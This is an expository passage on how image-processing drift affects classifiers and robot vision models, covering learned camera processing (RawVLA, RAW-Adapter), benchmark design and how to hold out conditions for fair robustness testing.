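Targeted generalisation means preparing a model for specified imaging conditions instead of for the best average performance over all conditions. Oala and colleagues support the idea with a conjecture by Krikamol Muandet, a learning theorist, that no rational learning algorithm can succeed across very different environments. If he is right, developers should match models to sites instead of looking for one model that is best everywhere.

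Some of the case needs only arithmetic. Let a(k,e) be the true accuracy of model k at site e, with E sites in total. Then

(1/E) Σ_e max_k a(k,e) ≥ max_k (1/E) Σ_e a(k,e)

The left side is the average accuracy when each site uses its own best model, and the right side is the average accuracy of the best single model. The left side can't be smaller, because the single model is also an option at every site, but it may be barely larger.

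The twelve-by-twelve experiment, in which networks trained on each of twelve data models and faced all twelve in testing, gives an idea of the size. These figures come from the published rankings and averages:

| | Cells | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions where the network trained on the same processing came first | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Average place of that network among the twelve | 4.1 | 2.1 |
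| Average score if every condition gets the network trained on the same processing | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Average score of the best single network used everywhere | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Matching the training to the site gained about three points over the best single network for cars, but nothing for cells. On both tasks, the network that most often came first was trained on images made with Malvar demosaicing, unsharp masking and Gaussian denoising. It came first in seven conditions for cells and five for cars, and never finished below sixth. A developer who insisted on matching would therefore often have replaced a network that did well across conditions with a worse one.

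Oala and colleagues propose choosing the most accurate network for each condition, whether or not it was trained to match that condition. This could never do harm if the laboratory knew the networks' true accuracies, but it can only measure them on a sample. Suppose it tests all twelve networks on 100 of its own cells, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of four percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the twelve measurements would on average be 1.6 standard errors too high, between 86% and 87%. Testing the networks on the same cells makes their errors correlated, which reduces the overestimate. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about three points, which is still most of the four-point gap between the best and worst cell networks in the experiment.

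The laboratory can avoid the exaggeration by using some of its cells to pick the winner and the rest to measure the winner's accuracy. This corrects the reported accuracy, but the choice may still be close to random.

Specialised networks also do badly at sites that process images differently from their training data. The car network trained on images processed with bilinear demosaicing, unsharp masking and Gaussian denoising ranked third on images processed the same way and last in five other conditions. A camera update that changes the processing without notice could create this mismatch at a site where the network was previously well matched.

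### Processing the raw data the same way everywhere

A site that can supply raw data can take the simpler option of running it through the data model that produced the classifier's training images. In the car experiment, every network would then keep its matched score, 0.71 on average, instead of dropping to 0.65. The laboratory needs only one classifier and doesn't have to choose among twelve using a few cells. Staff who check the results by eye can look at a second picture that their usual software makes from the same raw file.

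This removes only the drift that the image signal processor (ISP) causes, not the effects of a new lamp, lens or sensor.

### Drift optimisation

The training processing need not be the best processing for the classifier, since camera makers design ISPs for people. Drift optimisation adjusts the data model's settings θ together with the task model's weights w:

minimise over θ and w: L(Φ_Task(Φ_Proc(x_RAW; θ); w), Y)

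Drift forensics uses the same gradients to raise the loss of an already trained classifier. Learned processing uses them to lower the loss, training the processing parameters θ and the classifier weights w together. Oala and colleagues compared this with frozen processing, which keeps θ at its standard values and trains only w, using dim and bright versions of their raw images.

| Images | Processing | Cells, accuracy | Cars, overlap |
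|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | Learned | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |
| Dim | Frozen | 0.54 ± 0.21 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |
| Bright | Learned | 0.78 ± 0.08 | 0.74 ± 0.04 |
| Bright | Frozen | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

These numbers are averages over training steps as well as cross-validation runs, so they are not the accuracies of finished classifiers. Two classifiers that end up equally accurate can have very different averages if one learns faster. In an invented example, both classifiers average 0.30 until they reach 0.80, where they stay. One gets there after a tenth of the training and the other after half. Their averages over the whole of training are 0.75 and 0.55, almost the same as the two results for dim cells.

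The table is therefore evidence of faster and steadier learning. Over the first 60 passes through the data, learned processing was ahead by up to 25 points on dim cell images and varied less, which is useful when computing time is short. It made no difference on dim car images. Oala and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the task's low resolution, at which cars are little more than solid blocks.

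Images from the learned processing sometimes contain visible artefacts and look worse to people than those from the frozen processing. The gain on cells may come from the processing changing throughout training, which shows the classifier many versions of each cell, much as data augmentation would. A network trained on raw data with only demosaicing also averaged 0.75 on cells, so a learned ISP may not be necessary for the gain. On cars, the demosaicing-only approach averaged 0.60, and its developers judged it worse than either learned or frozen processing.

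None of these runs tested the classifier on another camera. The dim images were also simulated, so the experiment shows that learned processing can speed up training on simulated dim images of cells.

### Adjusting the processing to each picture

Oala and colleagues' learned settings are the same for every image, whereas *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) predicts settings for each one. It starts from a network pretrained on ordinary processed photographs, because labelled raw datasets are too small to replace that pretraining. A small added module predicts the brightness gain, the width of a smoothing filter, the white balance and a colour matrix from the raw image. The white balance can range between two classic rules, one assuming that the average of a scene is grey and the other that its brightest area is white. Further connections feed the intermediate images into the main network,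 so that information lost in a later step can still reach it. The additions total 0.2 to 0.8 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million in a ResNet-50.

To test it, Cui and colleagues built RAW-Bench, which applies 17 kinds of damage to raw data before any processing:

- **Light:** dimness, overexposure, flare, and dimness with flare.
- **Weather:** fog, rain, rain with fog, and snow.
- **Blur:** motion and defocus.
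- **Camera faults:** noise, a damaged sensor, moiré patterns, vignetting and chromatic aberration.
- **Other sensors:** colours translated to resemble an iPhone X or a Samsung Galaxy S9.

The tasks are finding objects in 4,259 photographs from a Nikon camera and labelling regions in 1,153 photographs from an iPhone XS Max. Even the sensor changes are simulated, by a program trained to convert one camera's raw data into another's. Cui and colleagues also used LOD, a collection of 2,230 real low-light photographs from one Canon camera, with 1,800 for training and 430 for testing. Because the training photographs are also real, results on LOD can show whether the method works on real dim photographs, but not whether training on simulated ones is enough.

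### A robot in dim light

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RawVLA*, went from simulated to real dim light with a robot. They worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. Before building anything, they changed one property of the picture at a time and kept the scene, task and robot the same. Exposure mattered most, with success high only near the normal setting and collapsing when the picture was very dark or very bright. The models tolerated mild noise but not moderate noise, and they failed when contrast was very flat or very strong. Colour changes did less harm to several of the models. Reducing the number of brightness levels hardly mattered until only four (two bits) remained.

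Their remedy leaves the robot model unchanged and puts an adjustable ISP in front of it. The ISP merges six consecutive raw frames to reduce noise, then computes

Z = 2^e · A · W · X

where X is the merged frame, W holds the white balance gains, A is a colour matrix and e sets the exposure, so that raising e by 1 doubles the brightness. A single tone curve follows, shared by all three colours. A network with about 890,000 parameters chooses these values from the brightness and colour of the incoming frames and from its own previous choices, which keeps the picture from flickering. It learns from the error in the robot's movements, with two extra penalties that pull the average brightness towards 0.48 and the colours towards a normal range.

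The table gives success rates (in percent) for one robot model, PI-0.5. LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects.

| Test | Light | Fixed processing | RawVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Extremely dim | 3.6 | 38.7 |
| LIBERO | Dim | 59.6 | 89.2 |
| LIBERO | Normal | 96.8 | 96.1 |
| LIBERO | Overexposed | 76.0 | 81.5 |
| LIBERO | Extremely overexposed | 21.8 | 66.7 |
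| Real robot | Normal | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| Real robot | Dim | 0.0 | 66.5 |

In LIBERO, training and testing used the same 40 tasks and the same five ranges of light, so those gains are for conditions the ISP was trained on. The real robot is a harder test because its ISP was not trained on any real dim images from these cameras. Liu and colleagues recorded raw images under normal light, made copies with 1/64 of the brightness and added noise, and trained the ISP on both. They then dimmed the room and ran 50 trials of each of four tasks, such as putting fruit in a bowl. The robot succeeded in two thirds of the trials.

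Training on simulated dim images was not enough by itself. DarkISP, a rival method trained on the same darkened images, succeeded only 11% of the time in real dim light and lowered success in normal light to 50%. The 0% for fixed processing is also a weak baseline, because the robot received almost black images and did not start to move. The experiment did not test a camera that simply brightened its images automatically, so it is unknown how much of the gain requires a learned ISP.

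A separate simulated experiment suggests that plain brightness correction accounts for much of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues trained the ISP with only the brightness and colour penalties, success averaged 49.9% on LIBERO with a second robot model. Adding the robot's movement error raised it to 51.3%. On RoboTwin 2.0, another set of simulated tasks, the same addition raised success more, from 47.9% to 57.1%. The LIBERO comparison needs caution because success was 62.2% in the main results for the same ISP and robot model, and fewer trials can't easily explain so large a difference.

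The benefit also depends on the model that receives the images. For two robot models that plan by predicting how the scene will look, RawVLA raised average success on LIBERO from 15.4% to 16.9% and from 17.5% to 17.7%. Liu and colleagues consider these increases too small to establish a gain. A learned ISP also doesn't always beat a fixed one. Across three robot models and all five light levels in LIBERO, average success was 43.0% with fixed processing, 68.8% with RawVLA and 20.6% with RAW-Adapter's processing steps. RAW-Adapter was at a disadvantage because it is designed to train the main network together with the processing, but this comparison kept the robot model frozen.

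### Optimising the camera itself

Image processing cannot recover light that the camera never recorded. *TaCOS* (2024) and *JOCA* (2025) optimise the camera itself in simulation. The resulting design suits the simulator's scenes, lighting and noise. If the simulator underestimates noise in dim light, for example, the search may favour short exposures that work badly on a real sensor. A developer should therefore photograph real objects with both the new design and an ordinary camera before ordering the new one in bulk.

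Changing an existing camera's exposure is cheaper, and Lens does so without simulation. Its large advantage over auto exposure disappeared when another team photographed the same pictures, so gains from new camera settings also need to be replicated in a second set-up.

### When practice on the test conditions is fair

Training on simulated drift can help when the change is planned, as when a laboratory is about to install a dimmer lamp. A classifier trained on dim images will naturally do well on dim images, which is what the laboratory wants. The test remains fair if the cells in it are new to the classifier and the simulated dimness matches the real lamp. The score then measures whether the classifier is ready for that lamp. It does not measure how the classifier would handle an unplanned change, and it would be unfair to use the same test to rank the classifier against one that was not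 trained on dim images.

The benefit of training on simulated drift can be narrow, as a haze experiment with RawVLA shows. Liu and colleagues replaced 95% of each picture's brightness with a uniform light grey, then trained a version of their network on pairs of clear and hazy pictures to undo the change. Success on LIBERO rose from 66.5% to 88.4%. But training and testing used the same strength and colour of haze, so the network learned to remove that particular layer of grey. The result doesn't show how it would handle thinner haze or real fog, which thickens with distance.

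The overlap between training and test drift can also be less obvious. Alongside RAW-Bench, Cui and colleagues propose randomly changing the brightness of raw images during training. Half the brightness factors come from a bell curve centred on 0.2 and half from one centred on 3.5. The benchmark's dim images use factors from 0.05 to 0.4, and its overexposed ones use factors from 3.5 to 5. Given the widths of the two curves, about 97% of the darkening factors and nearly half of the brightening factors in training fall within the test ranges. Better scores on dim images after this training suggest that it prepared the model for those conditions, but they are only weak evidence that the model can handle drift it wasn't trained on.

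### Holding out conditions

Developers already keep test images apart from training images. To learn about unfamiliar drift they have to separate the conditions too. For blood cells, the options include:

| Held out from training | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Slides only | New cells under the same simulated settings | The classifier is ready for those settings |
| Part of a range | Train at 1/2 to 1/8 of normal light, test at 1/16 | It copes with light somewhat dimmer than expected |
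| An algorithm | Train on the eight data models with bilinear or Malvar demosaicing, test on the four with Menon | It copes with unfamiliar demosaicing |
| A type of drift | Train on noise and colour changes, test on defocus | Its robustness extends beyond what it practised |
| A real camera | Train on simulated drift, test on photographs from a second microscope | It works with that microscope |

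The drift held out for testing has to differ substantially from the drift used in training. If a developer holds out one of the twelve data models at random, training still includes its demosaicing, sharpening and denoising in other combinations. A model trained at 1/2 and 1/8 of normal light will probably also work at 1/4, so holding out the middle of a range makes an easier test than holding out the end. Related types of drift should go on the same side of the split, because training on RAW-Bench's dim images and testing on its dim images with flare would not test an unfamiliar type.

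A developer with images from several real cameras can hold out each camera in turn, train on the others and test on the one held out. With five cameras, the average of the five scores estimates performance on a similar new camera, but five is a small sample. A customer who owns the lowest-scoring camera may care more about that camera's score than about the average.

Tuning also needs its own conditions. If a developer tries twenty strengths of simulated noise and keeps the one that does best on the held-out microscope, that microscope has influenced the training and no longer counts as unseen. The developer should make such choices using a third microscope, or at least a third range of settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions serve this purpose for ImageNet-C.

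Almost any variation in the training images can improve a network, so a developer who wants to attribute an improvement to the simulated physics should compare training on simulated drift with training on an equal amount of ordinary image augmentation, and repeat both with several random seeds.

### Gains on drift that training left out

In the experiments described earlier, a physical model added little to training. On full ImageNet, AugMix, which does not model a lens, came within a point of OpticsAugment on lens blur, and training on 3D corruptions did not help with ordinary web photographs.

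Cui and colleagues report more encouraging results. They varied brightness, colour, noise and blur in the raw data during training, and say this substantially improved results on unfamiliar conditions, both for RAW-Adapter and for other methods. Because the training already covers dim and noisy images, gains on new types of drift would have to appear on conditions it leaves out, such as snow, moiré patterns and sensor damage. All 17 conditions are simulated, including the two phone sensors.

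The real robot remains the clearest case in which training on simulated drift helped with a real camera. Its training and test images shared one type of drift, dimness, and came from the same three cameras. A comparable experiment for blood cells would train one classifier on images from simulated microscopes and another on images with ordinary alterations, then test both on labelled cells from a microscope not used in training either one.
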